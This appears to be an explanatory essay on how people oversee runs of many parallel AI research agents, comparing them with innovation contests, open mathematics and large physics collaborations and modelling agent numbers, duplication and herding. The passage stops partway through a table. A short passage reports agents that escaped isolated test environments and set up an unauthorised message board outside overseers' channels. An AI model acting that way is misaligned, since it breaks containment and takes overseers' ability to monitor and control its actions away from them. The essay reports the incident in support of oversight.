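# Overseeing many AI research agents at once: what innovation contests, open mathematics and big science teach

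## What a parallel research run looks like, and which human efforts resemble it

In a parallel research run, many AI agents work at the same time on one research problem or field, under a single budget. An agent is a language model connected to tools and run in a loop. It reads its instructions, takes a step such as running a program or searching the literature, reads the result and takes the next step, so it can carry out a long task with little supervision. In 2026 AI companies and university groups ran hundreds or thousands of agents at once on problems in mathematics, biology, engineering and machine learning. The agents often produced results faster than anyone could check them.

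The overseer, the person or team that sets up a run, still has to decide how many agents to start, what they may see of each other's work, how to divide the problem, and which results to accept. Innovation contests, open mathematics projects on the internet and physics collaborations with thousands of members also run research in parallel, and they have had to settle much the same questions. Researchers have studied each of them, but whether the lessons hold for agents depends on the details of how a run works.

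### The parts of a run

In many runs, a coordinator divides the task among subagents, which are agents that another agent launches to do part of the work. The coordinator can be an agent, an ordinary program or a person. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats breaking a goal into steps and running several subagents in parallel as ordinary abilities of an agent. The code around the model, which some developers call scaffolding and others a harness, supplies memory, tools and a way for agents to interact.

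Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, summarise a run of modest size. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had produced a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous question about the distribution of the zeros of a certain function. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, coordinated about sixty subagents and wrote some 31 million tokens of mathematics. (A token is the unit in which a language model reads and writes, roughly three quarters of a word.)

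Most runs also have a shared workspace, meaning any place where one agent can read what another has written, such as a message channel, a folder of notes or a server of draft papers. The workspace differs more from run to run than any other part, and it largely determines whether the agents behave like strangers working on the same question or like colleagues.

Agents may produce a proof, a forty-page draft or a report on a single gene. These are awkward to accept or reject whole, because one draft can contain both sound and unsound statements. It is more useful to judge each claim, a single checkable statement in an agent's output. Gusev and Bernal Neira recommend presenting all agent-produced work as claims, each listed with the checks it has passed and whatever remains unchecked. Some claims allow a machine check, a test that a program can decide, such as rerunning code. For the rest,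 a provenance record helps. This is a log that links each claim to the data, code, agent and earlier claims it came from.

### From prompt to stored proof: the Navier–Stokes run

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about ninety years nobody knew whether a three-dimensional flow that begins smoothly can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a breakdown, called a singularity, can occur when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the fullest account of the research run behind the proof.

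The run began on 1 September, when OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They had a new internal model that was doing unusually well on benchmarks, and they decided to try it on every Millennium problem still open, along with a few other important problems and some easier ones. The Navier–Stokes problem has four official versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down. The researchers suggested A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so that the run covered both possible answers. Every agent could run code, read a cached copy of the internet and send messages within its own group.

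Nearly 100 agents, working for about 50 hours, then solved one of the easier problems by showing that the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes with the viscosity removed) can develop a singularity even with no outside force. Because of this result, the researchers moved agents off the other Millennium problems and added the result to those agents' prompts. They also switched the agents mid-run to a further trained version of the model when it became available. They had encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After some time, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to combine the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance.

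That group had on the order of 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a proof assistant, a system in which people or models write a proof as code and a small program checks that every step follows. OpenAI released both the 166-page written proof and the Lean version. To reach the proof, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and used about 130 billion output tokens. Across all the problems, agents sent 4.9 million messages and used 300 billion tokens, so more than half of the tokens went to problems other than Navier–Stokes.

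OpenAI executives told reporters that solving the problem cost "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the software developer Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost a customer 15 million dollars at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share comes to about 6.5 million dollars, or roughly 650 dollars for each of the 10,000 agents. OpenAI's own computing cost was probably much lower. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention an outside guess of about one million dollars.

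Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes this workforce as "autonomous AI agents under their direction." Both parts of that description are about right. By OpenAI's account, the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results, so the mathematics came from the agents. But people oversaw the run by choosing the variants, moving the agents from problem to problem and deciding when one group should learn what another had found. The run might have gone differently without those decisions.

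### Three other runs of 2026

On 21 October, OpenAI, the biotechnology company PerturbAI and the institute Scripps Research announced a very different kind of run, in OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. The experiments were already finished, and what remained was to interpret the results. Scientists had used the gene-editing method CRISPR to disrupt 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains and had measured gene activity in about 7.7 million cells. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026), 1,946 agents running OpenAI's model GPT-Rosalind went through the material in 32 minutes. EconoTimes does not say whether each agent took one gene, though the numbers of agents and genes nearly match.

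According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI联手PerturbAI* (2026), agents separately analysed how cells had responded, searched the literature and connected the results to known biology, and the system then pooled their output into a "reasoning atlas". EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) describes the atlas as a searchable grouping of gene alterations, cell responses and related studies. On the largest workload, the many-agent system cited more than 700 sources, compared with 11 for a single agent. The researchers estimate that the same job would take one person months to a year, but they projected this from assumed reading times without timing anyone. Experts who graded a sample of reports blind mostly preferred the many-agent versions, but this doesn't show whether the biological explanations are true.

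Gusev and Bernal Neira, both at Purdue University, went the other way and specified almost nothing. Their procedure has three parts:

1. State a scope, which can be as narrow as one conjecture or as wide as a field.
2. Give the agents papers, software and permission to get more of both.
3. Ask for substantial, original and correct contributions, and say that there is no stopping point.

They supplied no scientific ideas. The agents chose their own problems, and an agent with no memory of the work had to review every result. The agents were later prompted to turn notes into papers, or to prove in Lean whatever they judged worth proving. Everything ran on one machine, mostly with GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The four subscriptions used cost 800 dollars a month in total. At metered prices, the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than 15,000 dollars.

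After those weeks, the two researchers had a repository of notes, drafts, code and formal proofs. They group it into 45 potential papers in five theoretical areas, including optimisation and thermodynamics, and 8 proposed programmes of laboratory experiments in catalysis. Only 22 of the 45 papers exist as complete drafts. They roughly estimate that writing up results as a paper used more tokens than obtaining them. They also estimate that reviewing everything would take them months.

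The fourth run most closely resembles a small scientific community. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a platform for discussing preprints, together with MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and many other institutions. The study grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35, and over twelve weeks 936 agents wrote 936 studies. The agents posted their work to a shared preprint server and exchanged around 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. They also kept a provenance ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. The human operators set up hardware, budgets and topics, and the rules barred them from writing code, debugging or editing papers. Most of the experiments trained or probed language models small enough that every result could be checked by rerunning the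 code. Maier and Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) both describe the output as rigorous but short on new ideas.

The number of agents is a poor measure of how large any of these runs was. If 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, the Navier–Stokes run used 880,000 agent-hours. The mouse-brain run had a fifth as many agents but used only about 1,000 agent-hours. Scientific Computing's *Stanford deploys 37,000 AI agents to create a virtual biotech* describes a system with more agents than all four runs combined. The Stanford team organised it like a biotechnology company to analyse clinical trials. How long agents work, and whether they can read each other's work, matter at least as much as how many there are.

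### Three human models

In an innovation contest, a sponsor publishes a problem and a criterion for success, and pays only for results. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars to the first team to make its film recommendation system's predictions ten per cent more accurate, and it paid out three years later. Sponsors use contests when they know what they want but not who can supply it or how. Many people try, mostly separately, and those who fail bear their own costs. OpenAI's separate groups, some trying to prove smoothness and others breakdown, somewhat resembled a contest.

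Open online mathematics has a shorter history. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large number of people could solve a problem together in public. As a test case, he proposed finding a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about patterns that must appear in any large enough part of a high-dimensional grid. The participants had an argument in less than two months and published it under the collective pseudonym D. H. J. Polymath. Gowers asked people to post small, unfinished ideas immediately instead of going away to think for a week. The Polymath format addresses the problem of scattered knowledge, where one person has a fragment that another needs and neither knows it. It has worked with dozens of active contributors, but not with thousands. The chat rooms in the 936-agent study and the message channels inside OpenAI's groups look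 much like this format.

Large physics collaborations exist because some instruments are too big for any one group. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, each have around 3,000 scientific authors. Members share a detector and its data, divide the analysis among working groups, and sign the papers together. Hardly anyone outside can repeat the measurements, so most of the checking happens inside, before publication. For the same reason, CERN has two general-purpose detectors with separate teams, so that each can confirm or contradict the other. Both teams announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in July 2012. The mouse-brain run, in which many agents analyzed one expensive dataset, is the closest to this model, though it had no second team to check the agents' results.

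### Four differences that could break the comparison

All three models developed around human workers, whom an overseer can't copy at will. Four differences between people and agents look important enough to decide whether a finding about people also holds for agents. These are hypotheses, and any of them could matter a great deal at one step of an overseer's job and hardly at all at another.

A thousand contestants are useful to a sponsor because they have different training and fail in different ways. Copies of one model share the same training, so they may fail together. Mistakes that several agents or reviewers share, usually because they run on the same or similar models, are called correlated errors. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a measurement in which a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes. Still, copies do not all do the same thing. *Verifiable Agentic Science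 on Public Infrastructure* describes thirty agents, ten from each of three model families, that planned a reanalysis of one published study of gene activity in bacteria. They proposed 18 different workflows, so at least one family must have produced six or more from ten copies of a single model. It is less clear whether that variety helps, since agents can take different approaches and still overlook the same problem.

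Agents also differ from people in their motives. A contestant who sees a thousand rivals may decide that the prize is no longer worth the effort, and a mathematician may hold back a good idea to publish it alone. An agent wins no money and builds no career, but its effort probably depends on more than its budget and prompt. Developers train models with rewards, and a model may well respond to whatever the overseer appears to be scoring. In the 936-agent study, Maier reports, negative results drew as many citations as positive ones once both earned the same credit. An overseer therefore probably can't ignore most of what economists know about prizes and rely only on what they know about information and the division of labour. Human reviewers also risk their reputations when they approve bad work. Agents have no reputation to lose, so Gusev and Bernal Neira want to measure each reviewing agent's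 record directly.

Agent runs may also reverse the economics of big science. An attempt at the Large Hadron Collider is expensive, so members plan at length before they measure. With agents, an attempt costs little, but reading the result carefully takes a lot of work. Google DeepMind argues that this is true of science in general, because agents have made conjectures abundant while testing them remains slow and expensive. But the gap differs widely between fields. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that in mathematics and program search a computer can verify a candidate at negligible cost, often as soon as it appears, whereas in biomedicine each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. The Navier–Stokes run fits her description, with 88 hours of search and 17 of formal checking. So does the mouse-brain run, where 32 minutes of analysis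 produced leads that still need laboratory work. Contest rules will probably transfer best where a program can score the entries, as Netflix's did, and worst where a person has to read them.

Finally, an overseer can reset agents, copy them and log what they do. The fresh reviewers at Purdue started with no memory of the work, whereas a physicist can't be made to forget a colleague's result before reviewing it. An overseer could also run the same problem twice, with messages between agents switched on and then off, and so directly test effects that studies of human teams mostly have to infer. In practice, full logging is less useful than it sounds. Gusev and Bernal Neira had the session logs and still could not say exactly how many subagents had taken part, only that there were thousands, and no person is going to read 2.7 million messages. The logs also cover only the channels the overseer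 knows about, and agents may use others. In July 2026, as Gusev and Bernal Neira recount, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its internal security tests had got out of their isolated environments and turned an outside service into an unauthorised message board, where investigators later counted about 1,200 agents.

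## Choosing how many agents to run and how to keep them from repeating each other

OpenAI used nearly 100 agents to settle the Euler problem and about 10,000 for Navier–Stokes. An overseer has to choose such a number before knowing how hard the problem is. If the agents' attempts are independent, probability theory gives a fair idea of how much another thousand agents would help. But attempts by copies of one model are not independent, so the number of agents can be a very poor guide to how much they will help.

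### The best of N attempts

Suppose each agent makes one attempt, a program scores it, and only the best score matters, as in a search for a proof or a faster algorithm. If the thousandth attempt works, the 999 failures waste only the resources they used. Adding agents doesn't change the expected average score, but it raises the expected best. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 independent attempts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 agents to 100 therefore gains almost a full standard deviation for 90 extra attempts, while gaining another 0.7 takes 900 more.

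Now let the agents have something in common. Write each agent's score, in standard deviations from the mean, as

√ρ × (shared part) + √(1 − ρ) × (own part)

Both parts vary randomly with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' scores. The shared part might reflect how well the model's training suits the problem, or a misleading phrase in a prompt that every agent received. Because the shared part is the same for all agents, picking the best one gains only from luck in its own part. The expected best score is therefore the figure for independent agents multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

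| Agents | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

At ρ = 0.5, a thousand agents reach about 2.3, which is worse than a hundred independent ones, and it would take about 3,000 to match them. An overseer will rarely know ρ in advance, but 0.5 is plausible. Gusev and Bernal Neira's panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes, which would correspond to a correlation of roughly 0.44 by the usual formula for averaging votes. The correlation may be different for agents that produce work rather than judge it.

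Real scores needn't be normally distributed either. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *ResearchGym*, took five prize-winning machine-learning papers, removed each paper's proposed method, and asked an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 to do as well. Averaged over the five tasks, a typical run achieved 0.39 of the published score, and the best of three runs achieved 0.76. But only 1 run in 15 beat the older method provided in the agent's starting files. Most of the gain from repeating came from avoiding broken runs, and very little from finding an exceptional one. An overseer whose agents often crash or stall should therefore expect the first few repeats to help a lot, but shouldn't expect the next hundred to improve results at the same rate.

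### How many directions a run covers

Sometimes the worry is less about the best score than about whether anyone tried the right approach at all. Say there are K possible directions and each of N agents picks one at random. A single agent misses a given direction with probability 1 − 1/K, and all N miss it with probability (1 − 1/K)^N. The expected number of directions that at least one agent tries is

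K(1 − (1 − 1/K)^N)

If 100 agents each independently pick one of 100 directions at random, they cover only about 63 because some pick the same one. Covering 95 directions this way takes about 300 agents, but 95 are enough if an overseer assigns each agent a different direction.

When agents choose independently, they cover the most directions on average if every direction is equally likely to be picked. The expected coverage is the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all the directions, where N is the number of agents and p is the chance that an agent picks that direction. Suppose there are 100 directions, and each agent has a 50% chance of picking one shared favourite and otherwise picks at random from the other 99. A hundred agents then cover about 40 directions. If the chance of picking the favourite rises to 90%, they cover about 10, and it takes 1,000 agents to cover as much as 100 agents with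 no favourite. Coverage matters more than the best-of-N calculation when the only approach that works is a neglected one.

### What contests show about the number of entrants

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) cites the economist Richard Nelson's 1961 work on parallel development efforts for the view that more independent approaches can produce better innovations. Economists who modelled contests mostly recommended fewer contestants, because each new rival lowers everyone's chance of winning and so everyone tries less hard. In some of the models, the ideal number of contestants is two.

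In 2008 Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu put both effects into one model. Each entrant made less effort as the field grew, but the contest had more chances of producing an excellent solution, so open entry could help or hurt depending on the contest. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* later corrected their theory by showing that some highly expert solvers may work harder in a bigger field, because they expect their best rival to be stronger.

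Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani had unusually good data for testing this. TopCoder, a company that runs programming competitions, split the several hundred entrants in each event into virtual rooms of at most 20. Every room in a division had 75 minutes to work on the same three problems. An automatic test suite scored the programs, and prizes depended on rank within the room. From 2004 TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. The data cover 9,661 contests on 645 problems, so the researchers could compare how people did on the same problem against different numbers of direct rivals.

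With more rivals, scores fell across the whole distribution, but the top score held up better than the rest. Whether the top score rose depended on how uncertain the problem was. TopCoder's designers tagged each problem with the areas of knowledge it drew on, such as graph theory or string parsing, and Boudreau and colleagues treated problems with more tags as more uncertain because no standard method covers them. Extra competitors discouraged each other less on the more uncertain problems and raised the best score there, but on the less uncertain ones the loss of effort outweighed the benefit of more attempts.

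In *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti followed 2,775 contestants through 755 contests with random assignment. Most contestants did worse when rivals joined, but the most skilled did better.

These are some of the best field experiments on the subject, but they capped each room at 20 people, so they can't show what the thousandth entrant adds. Open contests do get that big, and Netflix received entries from 5,169 individuals and teams. One reason to want so many entrants is that an extra one can bring a method that specialists wouldn't have thought of. On the contest platform InnoCentive, where a research problem attracts roughly 250 people, Lars Bo Jeppesen and Karim Lakhani found in 2010 that solvers were more likely to succeed when the problem lay further from their own field. An extra copy of the same model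 with the same prompt is much less likely to bring such a method.

### What is left of the effort effect

Economists' main reason for keeping contests small was that a crowd of rivals discourages effort. That mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because rivals can't discourage an agent that has no information about them. An overseer can also cap an agent's tokens as well as its hours, which comes closer to setting its effort directly than TopCoder could when it fixed how long people worked but not how hard they thought. Agents may still respond to whatever the overseer seems to be scoring, so a prompt that mentions a leaderboard or thousands of competitors could change how they work. An overseer could easily test this by giving agents the same task with prompts that mention either five rivals or five thousand.

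Under a fixed budget, adding agents has a result similar to the effort effect, because doubling their number halves what each can spend. In ResearchGym, scores mostly levelled off after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues resumed the best run on each task with another 12 hours and 10 dollars, but it didn't help. For that agent, a fresh attempt was a better use of money than a longer one. The agent ran on GPT-5, which dates from 2025. Newer models can keep going for much longer, so their scores probably level off later.

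*Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) compares splitting an exploration budget among parallel agents with using a single agent to teach a robot to make toast. Four Claude Code agents sharing a workspace took 4.9 hours and scored 92.2 on scenes they hadn't seen. One agent with a larger exploration budget took 13.7 hours and scored 63.3. With Codex, two agents only matched the score of one, but they finished in 9.2 hours instead of 14.2.

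Splitting the work among too many agents can also leave each with too little time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents committed to unpromising approaches too early. This happened even though the researchers had seen the problem in pilot runs and told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing a paper, unless a subagent judged the exploration sufficient. Running many short attempts will probably make this worse, since an agent in a short attempt has time only for its first idea.

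Economists had another reason for limiting entry, which Boudreau and colleagues mention only in a footnote. Somebody has to evaluate the entries. This one also applies to agents when a person has to read the results. An overseer may then be worse off with 1,000 entries than with 50, even if all 1,000 are good and distinct.

### How often people repeat each other

*Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* (2011) has the best numbers on how often people repeat each other's ideas. Kornish and Ulrich collected 1,368 ideas for products and businesses from five university classes of 47 to 63 students. Each student typically submitted five ideas without seeing anyone else's. Raters read overlapping lists of about 80 ideas and grouped those that were essentially identical. If at least 70 per cent of the raters who saw a pair had to call it identical, 87 to 96 per cent of the ideas in each class were unique.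 With a threshold of 50 per cent, 69 to 87 per cent were unique. Repetition was highest for the narrowest brief, which asked for classroom technology.

Kornish and Ulrich used the repeats to estimate how many ideas there were to find. Ecologists do the same with fish: catch some, release them, and see how often the same ones turn up again. If there are T equally likely ideas, N attempts should yield about

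T(1 − e^(−N/T))

different ones, which is a smooth version of the coverage formula above. The estimates came to about 1,100 ideas for classroom technology and between 2,000 and 2,800 for each of the other briefs. When Kornish and Ulrich dropped the assumption that all ideas were equally likely, the estimates rose slightly.

Kornish and Ulrich also sorted the ideas into general categories, such as products for travel or for carrying small items. Each class had found between 62 and 98 categories, out of an estimated 69 to 112. So roughly 300 ideas covered nearly all the categories but only a small fraction of the possible ideas. An overseer needs to decide whether two agents are repeating each other when their ideas share a category, or only when the ideas are the same. For research I would normally count approaches, since fifty small variations on one approach tend to fail together.

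They also found no sign that unusual ideas were better. If anything, the students gave higher ratings to ideas from larger clusters. Many agents may propose the same approach because it is sensible, and the waste lies in repeating it fifty times.

### How often models repeat each other

Agents given the same task can produce nearly the same method every time. One ResearchGym task was continual learning, which means teaching a network new things without erasing what it learned before. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked at more than 20 runs and found that every one trained a small add-on to the network and penalised changes to whatever mattered for earlier tasks. The agents gave their methods different names, including SACL, ELoRA and RS-LoRA. The other four tasks showed much the same pattern, even though the prompt strongly encouraged agents to look for ideas in the literature. The example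 code in their starting files often seems to have shaped their approach.

Isolating agents from each other may make repetition worse, although isolation helps people. Kornish and Ulrich summarise decades of brainstorming experiments in which people produced more ideas working alone than in groups, with no loss of average quality. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's ideas were much less diverse when each came from a separate session. This makes sense, because people bring different memories to the task, while every new session of the same model starts from the same place. Of all the methods, humans working without AI produced the most diverse ideas, followed by a human choosing the problem and the model proposing the solution. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but the explanation for the lost diversity doesn't depend on the model being weak.

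Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, measured the gap on a much larger scale. They generated 219,655 research ideas in 155 areas of science, using five agent designs that each ran on five models. They turned every idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed the average distance between ideas in the same area. The average was 0.554 for the agents, 7.5 per cent less than the 0.599 for human papers. Mathematics was the only one of 12 fields without a gap. The agents started from many different sets of papers, so I expect their ideas to be even more alike in a run where every agent gets the same prompt.

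Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, and ideas from two different agent designs were 0.572 apart. Mixing models or agent designs therefore closed a little over a third of the gap. A stronger model did not always search more broadly. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest spread of the five models, narrower than a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for more optimism. The researchers had 26 models propose hypotheses based on the puzzles in recent preprints, and 6,749 of the scientists who had written those preprints rated the results. They compared diversity using the text of the hypotheses, not the ratings. Models that answer directly clustered in what the researchers call a "hivemind". Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering,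 produced a wider range of hypotheses and differed more from each other. The researchers could not draw a robust conclusion about whether reasoning models were more or less diverse than the scientists. They also found no evidence that models from the same company were especially alike, so adding a model from a second company doesn't guarantee more varied hypotheses.

Reasoning did not restore one kind of idea. Scientists occasionally propose that two things are unrelated, or that a treatment has no effect. Every model, including systems that could search the web, did so less often than the scientists. In the coverage formula, this direction has a p close to zero, so adding agents is a hopeless way to reach it. OpenAI's researchers avoided the problem in the Navier–Stokes run by assigning each possible answer to some of the groups.

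### Whether variety improves the results

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) examined 11,000 attempts at MLE-bench, a set of 75 past machine-learning competitions. They recorded which types of model each agent planned to train in its first five ideas, and how evenly its plans were spread over those types. Agents with more varied plans won more medals, with a correlation of 0.57.

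The correlation is weak evidence, since the better language models could be better at both things. So Audran-Reiss and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they kept the model fixed, removed the instructions that encouraged variety, and told the agent to propose similar ideas. On 22 of the competitions, the share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5 to 38.6 per cent with one agent design and from 47.0 to 38.6 per cent with another. *FML-bench* (2025) reports that more exploratory agent designs did better when the model was the same, but that exploration wasn't decisive when the design was the same and the model changed.

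Roughly half of that drop came from just two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other approaches to fall back on. Variety protected them from depending on an approach they couldn't carry out. This is a different benefit from discovering a better idea, and it should shrink as agents become better programmers. Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter then for searching the space of solutions, an effect their experiment could not measure separately.

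### Setting up the run

Given all this, the most valuable thing an overseer can do is assign directions. Telling agents to be original isn't enough. All the agents in Tang and Yang's study had instructions of that kind. *TIDE* (2026) describes a similar failure in a system for finding problems in documents and code: parallel agents kept finding the same obvious ones, and telling later agents to look for what others would miss gave mixed results. Letting agents read each other's notes doesn't reliably prevent duplication either. In a run that *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) examines, two agents with shared notes built the same two features twice within 13 minutes. The first time, neither could see what the other was about to do. The second time, one agent had announced its plan, but the announcement would have reached the other only if it had reread the right note. (Shared notes can also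 cause herding, which is a reason to decide separately what agents may read.)

An overseer can assign each agent a method, a subfield, a possible answer or a set of starting papers. Starting papers are probably underrated. Tang and Yang found that agents' ideas stayed much closer to the papers they started from than later human work did. That is a weakness in a scientist, but it gives an overseer a simple way to make agents explore different ideas. At least one agent should be assigned to show the opposite of what the others are trying to show.

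Mixing models is worth doing even if the gain is uncertain, because the possible loss is small. In the earlier example of 1,000 agents with ρ = 0.5, the expected best result would rise from about 2.3 to 2.5 standard deviations if a mixture lowered the average correlation to 0.4. If half of the agents ran on a model that was useless for the problem, the other 500 would still reach about 2.15. Going by Tang and Yang's figures, mixing agent designs may help about as much as mixing models.

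Before agents start expensive work, the overseer can collect a short proposal from each one and merge the near-duplicates. Comparing descriptions of the core method is safer than comparing titles, because the ResearchGym names hid the repetition so well. Scoring each proposal separately for novelty can miss repetition across the set. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that a thousand ideas can each look new against the literature and still be a handful of templates. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a better measure. The overseer groups the proposals into clusters and computes an effective count, e^H, where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the cluster sizes and p is each cluster's share of the proposals. If 100 proposals each fall in their own cluster, the effective count is 100. If 50 of them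 share one cluster and the other 50 are all different, there are 51 clusters but the effective count is only about 14.

Merging duplicates saves money and reading time, but it can't add ideas that none of the agents had. In the TIDE experiments, removing duplicates afterwards did not help because the parallel agents had found only a couple of distinct problems. An overseer may also want to keep two or three agents on a promising approach, since some runs fail. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that a meaningful fraction of runs produce no result, and that averaging only the successful runs hides these failures.

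The overseer can use the same proposals to decide when to stop adding agents. If 95 of the first 100 are distinct, Kornish and Ulrich's formula gives an estimate of about 966 distinct ideas that the agents could produce, and another 100 agents should add about 86 new ones. If only 65 are distinct, the estimated total is about 107, and the next 100 agents should add roughly 25. The overseer can then compare the value of 25 new ideas with the cost of running 100 more agents and checking their proposals. The formula tends to underestimate the total somewhat because it assumes that all ideas are equally likely.

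T is only the number of ideas this model would produce under this prompt. An estimate of 107 may mean that the problem has few approaches, or that the model keeps repeating a subset of the possible approaches. To find out which, an overseer can run a small batch of agents with a different model or different starting papers and check whether their proposals fall into the existing clusters.

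## Deciding what agents may see of each other's work

An overseer who has given each agent a direction still has to decide what the agents may read once they start work. Agents that can see each other's results can skip whatever has already failed and build on whatever has worked. But they may also move to an approach just because others have chosen it, which economists call herding, and so stop exploring too early.

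The benefit of sharing is easy to calculate in a simple case. In the earlier example, 100 agents picking at random from 100 directions covered about 63 of them. If a second batch of 100 also picks at random, the two batches together cover about 87. If the second batch instead reads a list of what the first tried and picks only from the rest, the total is about 98. The harm from sharing is harder to see, because it consists of approaches that nobody tried.

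### How imitation can settle on the wrong answer

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a group can herd on a wrong answer even if everyone in it reasons well. This can happen when people choose one after another and see earlier choices but not the reasons for them.

Suppose agents must choose, one at a time, between two approaches, only one of which works. Each agent runs a small test that points to the right approach 70% of the time. It also sees every earlier agent's choice, but not their test results. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

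1. The first agent has only its own test, so it follows that and is right 70% of the time.
2. The second agent can infer the first agent's test result from its choice. If its own test agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two tests cancel out and it tosses a coin.
3. If the first two agents chose differently, their tests must have disagreed, so the third is in the same position as the first. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them, whatever its own test indicates.

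The third agent copies in step 3 because the first two choices together outweigh its own test. The first choice multiplies the odds in favour of that approach by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The second choice is weaker evidence because it may have come from a coin toss. A second agent repeats a right choice 85% of the time and a wrong one 65% of the time, so its agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Together the two choices give odds of about 3 to 1. A contrary test lowers them to 1.3 to 1, which still favours the approach the first two agents chose.

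The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have made the same choice either way. The fourth therefore faces the same 3 to 1 odds and copies too, as does every later agent, a pattern called an information cascade.

The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. Otherwise they disagree, and the process starts again. The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. A thousand agents that can watch each other do only slightly better than one agent working alone, which is wrong 30% of the time. If the agents instead tested separately and voted, a majority of 11 would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a majority of 101 about once in 77,000 votes.

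In this model, if agents published their test results along with their choices, later agents could add up the evidence, and the group would do as well as a large vote. Hiding early choices for a while also helps. If the first 25 agents choose without seeing each other's choices, their majority is wrong less than 2% of the time, so copying it afterwards does little harm. Because the odds in favor of a cascade's choice never exceed 3 to 1, one published test that is right more than about 75% of the time can overturn it. A proof checker would end a cascade immediately. Herding is more dangerous when agents make choices that nobody can check quickly, such as which approach deserves the next week of work.

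All of this assumes that the private tests are independent. If copies of one model share an error from the start, isolating them will still produce a large majority for the wrong answer.

### A contest with and without shared code

Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested the trade-off on people in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*. They recruited 733 members of TopCoder and randomly split them into three skill-matched groups of about 244. Each group had two weeks to write a program that annotated genetic sequences, a problem from Harvard Medical School. An automatic test scored every submission for speed and accuracy.

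In one group, everyone could read every submission's code as soon as it came in. In another, nobody could see anyone else's code until the contest ended. The third group kept code hidden for the first week and opened all of it for the second. Each group had $2,000 in prizes. In the group with immediate sharing, half the money went to the people whose code the winners said they had used.

| | Shared at the end | Shared from week two | Shared throughout |
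|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
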